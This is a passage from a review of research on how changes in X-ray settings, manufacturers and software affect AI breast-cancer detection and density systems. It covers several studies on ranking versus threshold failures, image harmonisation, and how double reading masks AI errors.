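The AUC fell, so the problem is at least partly in how the AI systems rank images. Both systems' AUC dropped by 0.04 even on images that radiologists would have accepted. But system B still ranked the worst images more accurately than the radiologists ranked the best ones, so a measurable loss doesn't by itself make an AI system unfit for use.

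Radiologists sometimes change their minds when they see the same case again, so part of their 17–18% disagreement is probably unrelated to image quality. Among the AI figures, only system A's 68% was statistically significant. Eighty mammograms are too few to estimate the size of the effects precisely, and averaging over five faults doesn't show which of them were responsible. This matters because a centre with noisy images would need a different remedy from one whose images have too much contrast.

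Simulating the whole examination gives researchers more control because they can change the radiation dose itself, whereas X-raying a patient repeatedly for this purpose would be unethical. In *Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset for the comparative evaluation of mammography*, Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues (2023) built 1,200 digital breasts at the US Food and Drug Administration and put a spiky mass in half of them. They simulated the paths of X-ray photons through each breast to a detector modelled on a Siemens machine, at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the recommended dose. They then trained neural networks to tell which images contained a mass.

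The AUC was similar at every dose. The paper's abstract reports a drop in performance at lower exposures, but also that the best result occurred below the recommended dose. Any effect of dose was evidently small and irregular.

This too is early evidence, and there are several reasons why the experiment might have missed an effect of dose:

- The dose comparison used only fatty breasts with masses of 7 mm radius, a fairly easy task.
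- The breasts contained no microcalcifications, which noise is especially likely to hide.
- The networks saw images of 224 by 224 pixels. Shrinking a mammogram that far can average out much of the noise that a low dose adds.
- Each test set had 50 images. With 25 masses among them, an AUC of 0.85 has a margin of error of about 0.11 either way, though using the same breasts at each dose makes comparisons somewhat more precise.

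Breast type had a clearer effect. Networks did best on the density they were trained on, and worse the more the test breasts differed from the training ones. But Sizikova and colleagues also made the simulated dense breasts smaller, compressed them to 3.5 cm and imaged them at 30 kilovolts, while the fatty ones were 6 cm thick and imaged at 28 kilovolts. Simulation removes confounding only for factors that researchers vary independently. They varied dose independently, but density, size, thickness and voltage changed together.

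### The same object, exposed 360 times

Alström, Bjerkén and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings*, tested a commercial AI system on images taken with a real X-ray beam, which neither of the previous two experiments did. They used a phantom, an artificial breast 36 mm thick containing a spiky mass about 16 mm across. Radiologists at their hospital in Sweden thought the mass highly suspicious. The team imaged the phantom on a Siemens machine at four voltages, six exposures and three combinations of anode and filter, repeating each five times, and did not change the image processing. The AI system, Transpara, scored the mass from 1 to 100.

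At very low exposures the scores fell sharply, and the system sometimes missed the mass. At higher exposures, the effect of exposure depended on the beam. With a tungsten anode and rhodium filter at 27 kilovolts, the combination the machine would select automatically, the score showed no clear trend with exposure. With a molybdenum anode and filter at the same voltage, it rose by about 12 points for every additional 100 milliampere-seconds of exposure. At the highest exposure with a molybdenum anode and rhodium filter, raising the voltage lowered the score by almost 3 points per kilovolt. An exposure effect measured with one beam may therefore not hold for another.

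Scores varied surprisingly widely even when the settings stayed the same. Five images taken at the machine's normal setting scored from 33 to 56, with a mean of 42. Five taken at half the exposure scored from 36 to 63, with a mean of 51. The higher mean at the lower dose could easily be chance, because with five images in each group the standard error of the difference is nearly 7 points. At ordinary doses, random variation between images was large enough to hide a moderate effect of the setting.

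If real tumours behave like this, one near the threshold could be flagged on one exposure but not on the next. Alström and colleagues note that the scores at normal settings spanned several of the system's risk categories. In routine use, however, Transpara analyses four views and bases its overall score on the most suspicious finding, which may make the result steadier. The phantom may also look unlike anything the system was trained on. The team could not say whether the variation came from the AI system or from their methods.

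A single phantom with a mass also can't show whether a higher score means better detection. Ranking would improve if only the mass scored higher, but if healthy tissue did too, the threshold would need to move. Distinguishing these cases requires many objects, with and without cancer, at each setting. *A systematic approach to study the effects of acquisition parameters* (Hernández, Pakarinen and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that uses human tissue samples outside the body. Researchers can expose these samples as often as they like, and the anatomy is real, although imaging a sample differs from imaging a whole breast in a living woman.

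### Compression and positioning

A default dose level applies to everyone a machine screens, so it can shift a whole centre's scores in one direction. Compression force and positioning vary between women and between radiographers, so they mostly spread scores out within a centre, although a centre whose staff all press harder than average would also differ consistently from other centres. A new threshold can't correct variation between individual images.

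Thousands of examinations at one centre will include a wide range of compression forces, but perhaps only one or two default dose levels. Testing the AI system on more women from that centre won't show how it responds to a third dose level. That requires images from another centre, or at least from a machine with a different setup.

The compression result from Lotter's team is mildly reassuring. With nearly 28,000 cancer-free examinations, the study would probably have detected a change in the ensemble's specificity of more than about one percentage point per standard deviation of force. An effect on sensitivity is much harder to rule out with 324 cancers. Commercial systems might also respond differently.

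The effect of compression is hard to isolate, even in a large patient study, because force affects the image mainly by making the breast thinner. Adjusting for thickness therefore removes much of the effect of force, but without that adjustment, the effect of pressing harder is mixed with that of having a smaller breast. Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing radiographers at the same centre who habitually use different forces, as long as appointments assign women to them more or less at random.

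Positioning was not among the seven parameters. *Artificial Intelligence for Assessment of Digital Mammography Positioning Reveals Persistent Challenges* reports how often it fell short at two US health systems. Software checked images against standard criteria, and 8.4% of the checks failed at one health system and 7.3% at the other. The most common faults were too little depth of tissue behind the nipple in the view from above, too little chest muscle, and a view from above turned too far to one side. The two health systems had much the same mix of faults, so comparing them would reveal little about how positioning affects AI cancer detection. It would be more informative to compare pairs of images from women whose radiographer repeated a badly positioned view, since the breast, the machine and usually the settings are the same in both.

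## Training on one manufacturer and testing on another

The experiments on beam settings and compression varied one or two parts of the imaging chain, but machines from different manufacturers differ in nearly every part, including the detector, the exposure rules and the image processing. *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers* (Hickman, Gomes and colleagues, 2025) measured the combined effect of these differences by training neural networks on one manufacturer's images and testing them on another's.

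The networks' task was to classify breast density, not to find cancer. The study used for-presentation images from OPTIMAM of 10,156 women aged 47 to 73, who were screened between 2012 and 2015 with normal results. The labels came from Volpara, a commercial program that estimates how much of the breast's volume is dense tissue. The networks had to identify women whose density was above 9.37%, the cut-off for the densest quarter of the group.

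One network trained on Hologic images, one on GE images, and one on equal numbers of Hologic, GE and Siemens images. Each training set had 2,169 women. The sets were small because OPTIMAM had so few images from manufacturers other than Hologic. In June 2022, 91.59% of the images in the whole database were from Hologic, 4.94% from GE and 0.72% from Siemens, according to Cancer Research UK (2022). There were too few Siemens images to train a network on them alone. The team then tested every network on four new groups of women, 540 with Hologic images, 540 with GE images, 395 with Siemens images and 552 with an equal mix of all three.

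| Test images | Hologic-trained AUC | GE-trained AUC | Mixed-trained AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hologic | 0.98 | below 0.70 | similar to Hologic-trained |
| GE | 0.56 | 0.97 | between the other two |
| Siemens | 0.90 | below 0.70 | highest of the three |
| Equal mix | second | lowest | highest of the three |

The GE-trained network had AUCs of 0.68 and 0.63 on images from the other two manufacturers. The Hologic-trained network did even worse on GE images, scoring barely better than chance. Both networks ranked the unfamiliar images poorly, so changing the threshold would not have fixed the problem. Testing the Hologic-trained network at a dozen centres would probably have missed the problem if they all had Hologic machines.

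### What explains the drop

Networks trained on different samples of women perform differently, so the team checked how much of the gap could be due to chance. It trained five more networks on separate sets of Hologic images, from 13,554 women in all, and tested each on the original Hologic test set. The AUCs ranged from 0.974 to 0.982, with a standard deviation of 0.003. The smallest drop, from 0.98 to 0.90, is more than 25 times that standard deviation.

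However, the team tested the extra networks only on Hologic images, so this control shows that the 0.98 was not a fluke, but not how much the 0.56 might vary. Networks that perform similarly on images from the manufacturer they were trained on can differ widely on images from another. Garrucho, Kushibar and colleagues (2022), in *Domain generalization in deep learning based mass detection in mammography*, trained eight detection methods on Hologic images. Each method found between 90% and 96% of the masses in new Hologic images, but between 25% and 78% of those in GE images. The eight methods had different designs, whereas Hickman's team used the same design each time, so its networks would probably vary less. A different sample of women screened on Hologic machines might have changed the 0.56 noticeably, but it is very unlikely to have closed a gap of 0.4.

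The women also differed between manufacturers. Those with Siemens images were older (62.0 years on average, compared with 59.7 for Hologic and 59.4 for GE) and had thinner, denser breasts. But the Hologic-trained network performed far better on Siemens images than on GE images, even though the GE group was much closer in average age and density to the women in the training data. Population shift may explain part of the drop to 0.90 on Siemens images, but it poorly explains the drop to 0.56 on GE images.

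The labels are a smaller concern. The cut-off for the densest quarter was 11.5% among the Siemens women and 9.05% among the GE women, so a single cut-off of 9.37% put well over a quarter of the Siemens group in the dense class. Some of the difference between the two groups may come from the density program rather than the women. AuntMinnieEurope's *Removing breast density distribution discrepancies pays off* describes a study that computed percentiles separately for Siemens, GE and Hologic machines to avoid this bias. However, a slightly misplaced cut-off mislabels only women whose density is close to it, and could hardly reduce an AUC from 0.98 to 0.56.

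The result has less clear implications for cancer detection. Judging density depends heavily on telling bright tissue from dark, and each manufacturer's processing alters that contrast. A tumour also has a shape and an edge, so a change of manufacturer probably affects density assessment more than cancer detection. The networks were also small research models, and the images are more than ten years old. The result is good evidence that a change of manufacturer can ruin a network's ranking, but it doesn't reliably indicate how much performance a commercial AI system would lose.

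The experiment also does not show which part of the machine is responsible. Siemens and Hologic use selenium detectors and GE does not, which fits the pattern of results, but the processing differs too. Repeating the test on for-processing images would help, because any remaining gap could not come from the manufacturers' processing. Hickman's doctoral project has covered both kinds of image, according to the University of Surrey's *Alistair Hickman*. A PhD project at the same university, described in UKRI's *Development and use of new and derived data*, alters for-processing images to look as if they were made with a different detector, beam, dose or processing program, which would let researchers change one of these at a time.

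### Making the images look alike

Adjusting an AI system's scores cannot correct its ranking of cases, so researchers have tried changing the images instead. In one of the more thorough early attempts, Garrucho and colleagues trained a network to draw a box around each mass, using 2,864 Hologic mammograms from OPTIMAM. They tested it on five unfamiliar sets: Siemens, GE and Philips images from OPTIMAM, and two Portuguese collections, INbreast and BCDR.

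The team's most useful single technique was intensity standardisation, a method from magnetic resonance imaging. The program finds where certain landmarks in the distribution of grey levels usually fall in the training images, then stretches or compresses the grey levels of each new image so that its landmarks match. The table gives the sensitivity of their most robust detector, Deformable DETR, at 0.75 false marks per image.

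| Test images | Unaltered | Standardised |
|---|---|---|
| Hologic, UK | 94.8% | 94.2% |
| Siemens, UK | 96.4% | 93.1% |
| GE, UK | 77.1% | 93.4% |
| Philips, UK | 80.4% | 89.6% |
| INbreast, Portugal | 85.8% | 96.9% |
| BCDR, Portugal | 73.2% | 72.9% |

As in Hickman's experiment, training on Hologic images transferred well to Siemens images but poorly to GE ones. The two studies used the same database, so they are not fully independent, but the tasks were different. The comparison holds the number of false marks constant, so a uniform shift in scores cannot explain the losses. A simple change of grey levels recovered most of the loss on GE images, which shows that the original images contained the information needed to find the masses missed before, but in a form the network couldn't use. Because the GE set had only 85 masses, the exact gain is uncertain, but the 95% confidence intervals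 before and after the change do not overlap.

Standardisation helped on INbreast but not on BCDR, although both sets of images came from the same Siemens model, the MammoNovation. In BCDR, 15% of the masses were under 5 mm across and 55% were benign, compared with fewer than 1% and 9% in the training set. A version of the detector with standardisation and two other techniques found only 28% of BCDR's smallest masses. The poor results on BCDR seem to come mainly from these differences in the masses, which adjusting brightness cannot correct. BCDR also stores its images with only 256 grey levels, which may have contributed.

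The team then trained this version further on a fifth of the BCDR cases, which raised its sensitivity there from 73% to 87%. They did the same with the UK sets, training each network on a fifth of the cases from the set it was tested on, but sensitivity fell slightly. For GE, a fifth of the cases meant about nine women. A network can easily learn the peculiarities of so few women and lose more useful things it had learned, so a little local training may not help a centre with a new machine.

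### Histogram matching in LUMINA

Pan, Durak and colleagues (2026), in *LUMINA*, use a more exact version of the same idea. LUMINA is a public collection of 1,824 images from 468 patients at a hospital in Istanbul, taken on machines from six manufacturers. The method forces the grey levels of each image to follow the distribution in a reference image:

1. Invert any image stored as a negative, as Fujifilm's are, so that dense tissue is bright.
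2. Separate the breast from the background by keeping only pixels with a grey level above zero. Otherwise the large black area around the breast would dominate the calculation.
3. For every grey level p, work out C_s(p), the share of breast pixels in the source image with a level of p or lower. Do the same for the reference image to get C_r(q).
4. Match each level p to the level q at which the two shares are closest:

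T(p) = the q that minimises |C_s(p) − C_r(q)|

5. Replace every breast pixel of level p with T(p), and leave the background black.

Suppose that 30% of the breast pixels in the source image have a level of 900 or lower, and 30% of those in the reference image have a level of 1,400 or lower. The program then changes every pixel at 900 in the source image to 1,400. After it has done this for all levels, the two images have nearly the same overall brightness and contrast.

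The calculation never reverses the order of two pixels, so a brighter spot does not become darker than its surroundings. But it applies one curve to the whole breast, so it cannot undo the work of manufacturers' software, which adjusts contrast region by region and sharpens edges. It cannot remove noise or blur either. It can also remove real differences between breasts. A fatty breast has fewer bright pixels than a dense one, and matching both to a single reference removes the manufacturer's style but also some of that difference, which a density classifier relies on in part.

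Pan and colleagues nonetheless found that accuracy and AUC were higher with matching than without it in all three tasks: telling malignant from benign cases, predicting the radiologist's risk category, and grading density. With matching, the best networks reached an AUC of about 0.94 for malignancy and 0.89 for density. The paper divides the manufacturers into "high-energy" and "low-energy" groups. Results improved most on the low-energy images, which were in the minority.

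These gains don't show that the method works on an unfamiliar machine. The team split the patients into five groups and tested on each in turn after training on the other four, so most manufacturers appeared in both training and test images. IMS supplied 1,326 of the 1,824 images, while Siemens supplied 16, GE 8 and Carestream 4, too few for a result on any of those three to mean much.

A follow-up from the same group in August 2026 provides the missing test. Pan, Durak and colleagues (2026), in *BreastMammo and DenseMammo*, trained a density classifier on two new datasets and tested it on two that it had not seen. Instead of converting everything to one style, they made four extra versions of each training case, blending the original image I with its matched version T(I):

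I_new = α × T(I) + (1 − α) × I, with α = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1

The reference image was picked at random from the other training dataset. The network was therefore trained on the same breast, with the same density label, in a range of styles, which made it less likely to rely on any one style. Picking at random also avoids having to choose a reference for each new centre. The AUC rose from 0.835 to 0.864 on one unseen dataset, TNMammo, and from 0.817 to 0.861 on LUMINA.

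Those gains were useful, but much of the gap remained. The same type of network had reached AUCs of about 0.95 and 0.98 in tests within the two datasets. The remaining gap could come from differences between machines that histogram matching doesn't address, from differences between the women screened, or from radiologists grading density differently.

### Errors in the files

Some differences between datasets are unrelated to how the X-rays were taken. In *MammoClean*, Zafari, Pan and colleagues (2025) present a program that checks public mammography datasets for inconsistencies and corrects them. They found that about 23% of the 20,000 images in VinDr-Mammo, a Vietnamese dataset, had inverted intensities, with a bright background and a dark breast. A radiologist would notice this at once, but software that reads the pixel values directly receives a negative image.

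To measure the effect, the team inverted the images of 30% and then 60% of the patients in a Chinese dataset. The networks performed noticeably worse as the proportion rose. Unlike most acquisition shift, this fault is easy to find and completely reversible. But if one centre's export software inverts its images, evaluators comparing centres may mistakenly attribute the poor result to the X-ray machine.

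Zafari and colleagues also describe clear differences in contrast between manufacturers but are more cautious about correcting them. Most contrast-enhancement methods have parameters that may need different values at different centres, and they want large-scale tests before anyone relies on these methods. Their own experiments covered only inverted and mirrored images in a single dataset, which does not show that the full clean-up helps a network process images from a machine it was not trained on.

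### Training on several manufacturers

Another approach is to leave the differences in and train on all of them. A network trained on an equal mix of three manufacturers' images adjusts itself to reduce its average error:

average error = (E_Hologic + E_GE + E_Siemens) / 3

A rule such as "tissue above this grey level is dense" may work well on Hologic images and badly on GE ones. It would lower the first term but raise the second, so training favours features that work for all three manufacturers, such as the pattern of the tissue. In Hickman's experiment, the mixed-trained network did about as well on Hologic images as the Hologic-trained one, although its training data included only a third as many women imaged on Hologic machines.

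The mixed-trained network did worse than the GE-trained network on GE images, and Hickman and colleagues suggest raising the share of GE images in training. They estimate a 96% probability that the mixed-trained network is better overall than the GE-trained one, but only a 75% probability that it is better overall than the Hologic-trained one. Pan and colleagues also warn that merging images from several centres without aligning them can produce a worse network than training on images from one centre, and if most of the cancers in a pool come from one source, the network may learn to recognise the source.

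The mixed-trained network was also never tested on an unfamiliar manufacturer, since its training set included all three manufacturers in the test sets. The experiment shows that including a manufacturer's images helps with that manufacturer. To find out whether variety also helps with a new one, the team would have had to train on, say, Hologic and GE images and test on Siemens ones. Variety may not be enough, because the formula has no term for a fourth manufacturer or for future software. If all the training machines share some property, nothing discourages the network from relying on it.

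Synthetic images can fill some of the gaps. Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual contrastive learning*, used a generative model to produce a version of each image as another machine might have taken it, then trained a network to represent both versions in the same way. This improved results most for machines that were rare in the training data. A later paper on the method, *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning* (2024), reported substantial gains for some rare machines when there were fewer than 20,000 labelled images. But the generative model needs example images from a machine to imitate it, so it offers little help with machines that no centre has installed yet.

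Much larger training collections have not solved the problem either. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift*, Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested 15 foundation models, large networks that developers train once on a broad set of images and then adapt to many tasks. They left each model unchanged, trained a simple classifier on top of it with one dataset, and tested the classifier on other datasets from around the world. The AUC for breast density fell by an average of 0.092. Two models trained on mammograms together with text had the best results overall. But extra training on a large American mammography collection reduced the average cancer AUC of DINOv3, a model trained on everyday photographs, from 0.677 to 0.626 on outside datasets.

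These datasets differ in patients and labels as well as machines, and some contain scanned film, so the figures do not measure acquisition shift alone. The team considers the cancer comparison between familiar and unfamiliar datasets too noisy to interpret, because the datasets define cancer differently. A plot of the models' internal representations is more informative, and shows that images still grouped by dataset even in the models that generalised best to unfamiliar datasets.

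Knowing which manufacturers are in a training set also gives only a rough idea of what the set covers, since a set that is one-third Hologic may include only two or three of the company's software versions. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, a software upgrade to the mammography equipment tripled a commercial AI system's flag rate.

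## A seven-site evaluation in the UK and Hungary

*Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023), the largest study of this kind, found that a commercial cancer detector performed well across manufacturers, unlike Hickman's density networks. The team ran Mia 2.0, an AI system from the London company Kheiron Medical Technologies, on 275,900 screening examinations of 177,882 women from 2009 to 2019. About 1% of the examinations were of women with a known cancer, as expected in ordinary screening.

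The examinations came from seven sites but only four centres, because four of the sites belonged to the Hungarian centre, MaMMa Klinika. The team used images from each centre's main manufacturer, so each manufacturer's result comes from a single centre.

The AI system did not affect the women's care. The team simulated what would have happened if the system had replaced the second of the two human readers, and also reported how it performed alone.

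| Centre and manufacturer | Examinations | Recall rate, two humans | Recall rate, human + AI | Sensitivity, two humans | Sensitivity, human + AI | AI alone, sensitivity | AI alone, specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds, Hologic | 64,645 | 5.1% | 5.1% | 87.1% | 84.8% | 79.9% | 89.2% |
| Nottingham, GE | 69,045 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 85.5% | 83.5% | 76.9% | 89.6% |
| Lincolnshire, Siemens | 58,800 | 3.6% | 3.6% | 85.6% | 83.4% | 77.3% | 89.9% |
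| Hungary, IMS Giotto | 83,410 | 9.2% | 7.8% | 88.8% | 87.5% | 85.7% | 96.1% |

Sensitivity was about one to two percentage points lower with AI at every centre. The team argues that this understates the AI system's sensitivity, because a cancer that only the AI flagged counted in its favour only if records later showed an interval cancer, and those records were incomplete.

For each centre, the team tested whether a human plus AI was non-inferior to two humans, meaning no more than 10% worse in relative terms. For sensitivity, the ratio of human plus AI to two humans had to have a 95% confidence interval entirely above 0.9. Every centre passed on every measure. The lowest sensitivity ratio was 0.97, with an interval from 0.96 to 0.99, so the result did not depend on a generous margin.

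For specificity, though, a 10% relative margin is very loose. Nottingham's two readers had a specificity of 97.9%. A 10% relative fall would lower it to 88.1% and produce almost six times as many false positives. The test on recall rate was a much better safeguard, since 10% more recalls in Nottingham would raise the rate from 2.8% to only 3.1%. But the AI system alone would probably have passed the specificity test against Nottingham's first reader (89.6% against 97.3%, a ratio of 0.92) while flagging nearly four times as many healthy women.

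### How double reading hides AI errors

In the simulation, if the AI system agreed with the first reader, their decision was final. If they disagreed, the team used the original arbitration decision or, if there had been no arbitration, the second reader's decision, which in those cases matched the first reader's. Either way, the outcome was the same as the original one, so the AI system could change an outcome only by agreeing with a first reader whom arbitration had overruled.

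Even a useless AI system that never flagged anyone would fail the sensitivity test only narrowly. First readers had flagged 2,086 of the 2,310 cancers found at screening. In those cases the AI system would disagree with the first reader, the historical recall would stand, and the simulation would still find 90.3% of the cancers. An AI system that flagged everyone would miss none of the 2,310, and its only extra recalls would be women whom the first reader had wanted to recall but arbitration had cleared.

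The rule also hides benefits. The AI system flagged 111 of 373 interval cancers, but only 27 of these led to a recall in the simulation, because the first reader had seen nothing suspicious in most of the flagged cases.

False flags do show up in the arbitration rate, which rose from 3.3% to 12.3%. If one arbitration takes as long as *a* ordinary readings, the share of human reading time saved is

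saving = 1 − (1 + 0.123a) / (2 + 0.033a)

This gives a saving of 44.8% if arbitration takes as long as an ordinary reading and 30.0% if it takes four times as long, the two ends of the range that Sharma and colleagues report. If arbitration does take four times as long, the saving would disappear at an arbitration rate of about 28%. A centre where the AI system flagged three times as many women as in Leeds would exceed that rate, even though its simulated sensitivity would look no worse. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* also warns that retrospective simulations may underestimate the arbitration burden.

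Real arbitrators may decide differently from their predecessors. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this with a different AI system, made by Google. Twenty-two readers arbitrated 8,732 cases from two London centres in pairs. The team counted any cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including cancers found at the next screening round, so all the sensitivities are low.

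| | Two humans | Human + AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity before arbitration | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Sensitivity after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Specificity before arbitration | 91.3% | 88.2% |
| Specificity after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |

Arbitration removed nearly all of the difference between the AI system and a second human reader. The readers overruled 2,307 of the AI system's 3,124 false positives. They also overruled its flags on 93 women who did have cancer, though in many of these cases it had marked the wrong place. If acquisition shift had made the AI system moderately worse at one centre, the figures after arbitration might barely have changed.

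The same filtering happens in live use. In the GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an AI system flagged 1,345 examinations for additional human review, which led to 55 recalls and 11 cancer diagnoses.

### The thresholds and the machines behind the labels

The results for the AI system alone are a better guide to acquisition shift. Specificity at the three UK centres was between 89.2% and 89.9%, although Sharma and colleagues describe Hologic's images as emphasising sharp features the most and Siemens's as the softest. All three centres belong to the same screening programme, with the same age range and three-year interval, so differences between the women are unlikely to have cancelled out large effects of the machines at all three.

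The strength of this evidence depends on how Kheiron set its thresholds. It fixed them in advance using data from women outside the study, aiming for similar sensitivity and specificity when counting only screen-detected cancers. The paper does not specify whether those women came from the same centres or whether all centres shared one threshold. Local data outside the study did exist, because the team removed a random 6% of women before the analysis, for reasons the main text does not give. If all three UK centres shared one threshold, their close agreement is good evidence that scores varied little between manufacturers. If Kheiron tuned each threshold locally, similar specificities would be expected anyway, and the results mainly show that the system still ranked cases well.

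Hungary does not fit the pattern, as the AI system flagged only 3.9% of healthy women there, compared with 10–11% in the UK. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to regional differences, but only the Hungarian centre contributed IMS Giotto images, so the machines could also be responsible. Part of the gap may come from how the team measured specificity. They counted only women with a clear mammogram nearly three years later, although Hungary screens every two years. Human double reading recalled 5.3% of these women but 9.2% of all Hungarian participants. Fewer than 1% of participants had cancer, which is too few to explain the difference, so the women who counted towards specificity were evidently easier to clear than the rest.

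The main text doesn't list machine models or software versions. Each centre probably used several over the ten years, and pooling their results can hide one on which the AI performs poorly. If a version accounted for 5% of a centre's examinations and raised the false-positive rate from 10% to 30%, the centre's overall specificity would fall only from 90% to 89%, a change too small to notice in the table above.

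Sharma and colleagues also declare that 11 of the 15 authors were current or former employees of the company and two were paid consultants. However, an outside research organisation carried out the main statistical analysis.

### Google's AI system at five English services

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), Kelly, Wilson and colleagues tested the Google system more widely, in a project involving the company, NHS hospitals and universities. The retrospective part covered 115,973 women at five services, mostly screened in 2015 and 2016. Of the examinations, 71% used Hologic machines, 22% Siemens and 7% GE. One service used only Siemens machines.

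Over the same 39-month follow-up, the AI system's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first reader. Its specificity was slightly lower (94.3% against 95.2%) but within this study's margin of five percentage points. For cancers found at screening, its AUC was 0.978. The system maintained its performance at all five services.

This is good evidence about ranking, but it does not show that a fixed threshold works across centres, because the team chose a separate threshold for each service from earlier local examinations. According to Warren and colleagues, the team used 10,000 cases from each of the two London centres, and Google said it would do the same before clinical use at any NHS centre.

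The team compared the AI system with the first reader by age, ethnicity, deprivation and breast density, and found no systematic disadvantage for any group. For two groups, the team could not rule out that the AI system's sensitivity was more than five points lower than the first reader's. One was women from the most deprived tenth of areas, where the AI system's measured sensitivity was seven points higher, but the interval ran from 10 points lower to 24 higher. The other was women of mixed ethnicity, who had only 21 cancers among them. The AI system did especially well on women attending for the first time, flagging 7.1% of them, while first readers wanted to recall 11.8%.

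Kelly and colleagues describe performance as essentially consistent across the three manufacturers, but it differed between two Hologic models. The AI system flagged 10.9% of examinations from the newer Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of those from the older Lorad Selenia. The newer model took only 4,692 of about 82,500 Hologic examinations, so the Hologic average was still under 6.6%, and a table by manufacturer would have hidden the problem. The newer model's examinations included perhaps 35 screen-detected cancers, too few to establish whether the system's ranking of examinations was also worse.

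The AI's performance on Siemens images is harder to judge. These images made up 0.9% of the training set, and Warren and colleagues found that sensitivity on them was 5.7 percentage points lower with AI than with two human readers. This estimate is based on 35 cancers, with an interval from 14.3 points lower to no difference. All 35 came from a centre where 88% of examinations were from Hologic machines, so the centre's single threshold may have suited Hologic images better. In the larger study, the all-Siemens service had its own threshold.

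### The same centres, eight years later

The prospective part took place between November 2023 and February 2024 at two of the five services, with 12 screening sites across London. The AI system scored 9,266 new examinations, but nobody used the results for patient care. The team had set the initial thresholds using historical data from the same services.

The initial thresholds were too low. The AI system flagged 11.3% of examinations at one service, where the first readers wanted to recall 3.8%, and 12.3% at the other, where they wanted to recall 5.3%. After about two weeks, the team raised the thresholds, aiming for a flag rate no more than two percentage points above the first readers' recall rate. That recall rate was then 4.7% at both services. The AI system flagged 6.7% of examinations at the first service, just meeting the target, but still flagged 10.0% at the second.

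The AUC for individual breasts was 0.98, the same as in the retrospective data with a similarly short follow-up. The threshold seems to have failed while the system's ability to rank cases held up, although a sample of 73 cancers is too small to rule out a modest loss. Kelly and colleagues name the introduction of the Selenia Dimensions as one likely cause, along with changes in the readers and the mix of cases. The initial flag rates were indeed close to the 10.9% seen on that machine in the older data.

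An AI system that had passed a five-service evaluation needed new thresholds at two of those services. The only warning in the retrospective study was in its breakdown by machine model, and it came from 4% of the examinations. Testing at five more services that used the old machine model would not have made the warning any clearer.

### The DREAM ensemble in Los Angeles

An earlier case shows a ranking failure that had not appeared at two test sites. The DREAM challenge ensemble, whose errors Lotter's team compared with machine settings, was trained on images from Washington State. *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* (Schaffter, Buist and colleagues, 2020) tested it on other women there and then in Sweden, where it performed even better. *External Validation of an Ensemble Model for Automated Mammography Interpretation*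 (Hsu, Hippe and colleagues, 2022) tested it at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), on 37,317 examinations, weighted to represent the centre's full screening population.

| | Washington State | Sweden | UCLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble AUC | 0.895 | 0.923 | 0.852 |
| Radiologists' sensitivity | 85.9% | 77.1% | 82.6% |
| Radiologists' specificity | 90.5% | 96.7% | 93.0% |
| Ensemble specificity at the same sensitivity | 76.1% | 92.5% | 69.7% |
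| AUC of ensemble plus radiologist | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.935 |

Schaffter and colleagues suspect that the Swedish cancers were easier to detect because women there went longer between screens. If so, the good Swedish result was weaker evidence of robustness than it seemed. Radiologists did about as well at UCLA as in Washington State, so harder cases do not seem to explain the drop at UCLA.

Every UCLA examination came from a Hologic machine, which Hsu and colleagues describe as similar to the earlier two groups, so a different manufacturer does not explain the loss either. The models, software or settings could still have differed. The Swedish images date from 2008 to 2012 and the UCLA ones from 2010 to 2019, a period in which Hologic changed both its machines and its processing. Neither paper reports results by model or version, so the equipment's share of the loss is unknown.

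The women at UCLA clearly differed from the earlier groups, which were mostly White. Of the UCLA examinations with a recorded ethnicity, 41% were of women of other ethnicities. About 6% of the UCLA examinations were of women who had already had breast cancer, and surgical scars can look like tumours. Among these women, the ensemble combined with the radiologist's decision had a sensitivity of 59.6%, compared with 85.0% for the radiologist alone. This group is too small to easily explain the whole drop in performance.

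The last row of the table is another example of a human reader masking an AI failure. With the radiologist's decision as an extra input, the AUC at UCLA was within 0.01 of the other two, so anyone who had evaluated only the combination would have concluded that the ensemble generalised well.

### What "non-inferior at every site" covers

The result from Sharma and colleagues supports replacing the second reader with Mia 2.0 at a centre much like one of the four, if the centre keeps a human first reader and arbitration. Such a centre could expect to find nearly as many cancers as before. The results for the AI system alone also make it unlikely that Mia's ranking would fail badly on images from any of these manufacturers.

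The case is weaker for uses with less human backup. If an AI system clears low-risk examinations that nobody then reads, it will miss every cancer it scores too low. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company and the Hungarian centre later used an AI system in live screening as an extra reader after the usual two. In that role, a woman whose examination scores low has still had ordinary double reading.

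The evaluation also did not test whether a threshold still works after a centre changes its machines or their software. Mia was non-inferior on ten years of Hologic images from Leeds, but the company that makes it also made the AI system whose flag rate tripled after the software upgrade in Aberdeen.

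## A software upgrade in Aberdeen

Kheiron's AI system, Mia, needed a new threshold in Aberdeen, and then a second one. The version used there (2.0.1) was almost the same as the one that had done well in the seven-site evaluation (2.0), and the women belonged to a very similar screening programme. Clarisse de Vries and colleagues at the University of Aberdeen describe the case in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (2023). They tested Mia on 55,916 examinations from north-east Scotland, from April 2016 to March 2019. The images came from five Hologic Selenia Dimensions machines, and the team knew of no differences between the machines at the start. Screening had found 450 cancers, and another 156 were interval cancers.

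Kheiron supplied the thresholds but ran Mia without access to the diagnoses. University researchers analysed the results in a secure environment that the company could not enter.

### A threshold that flagged almost half the women

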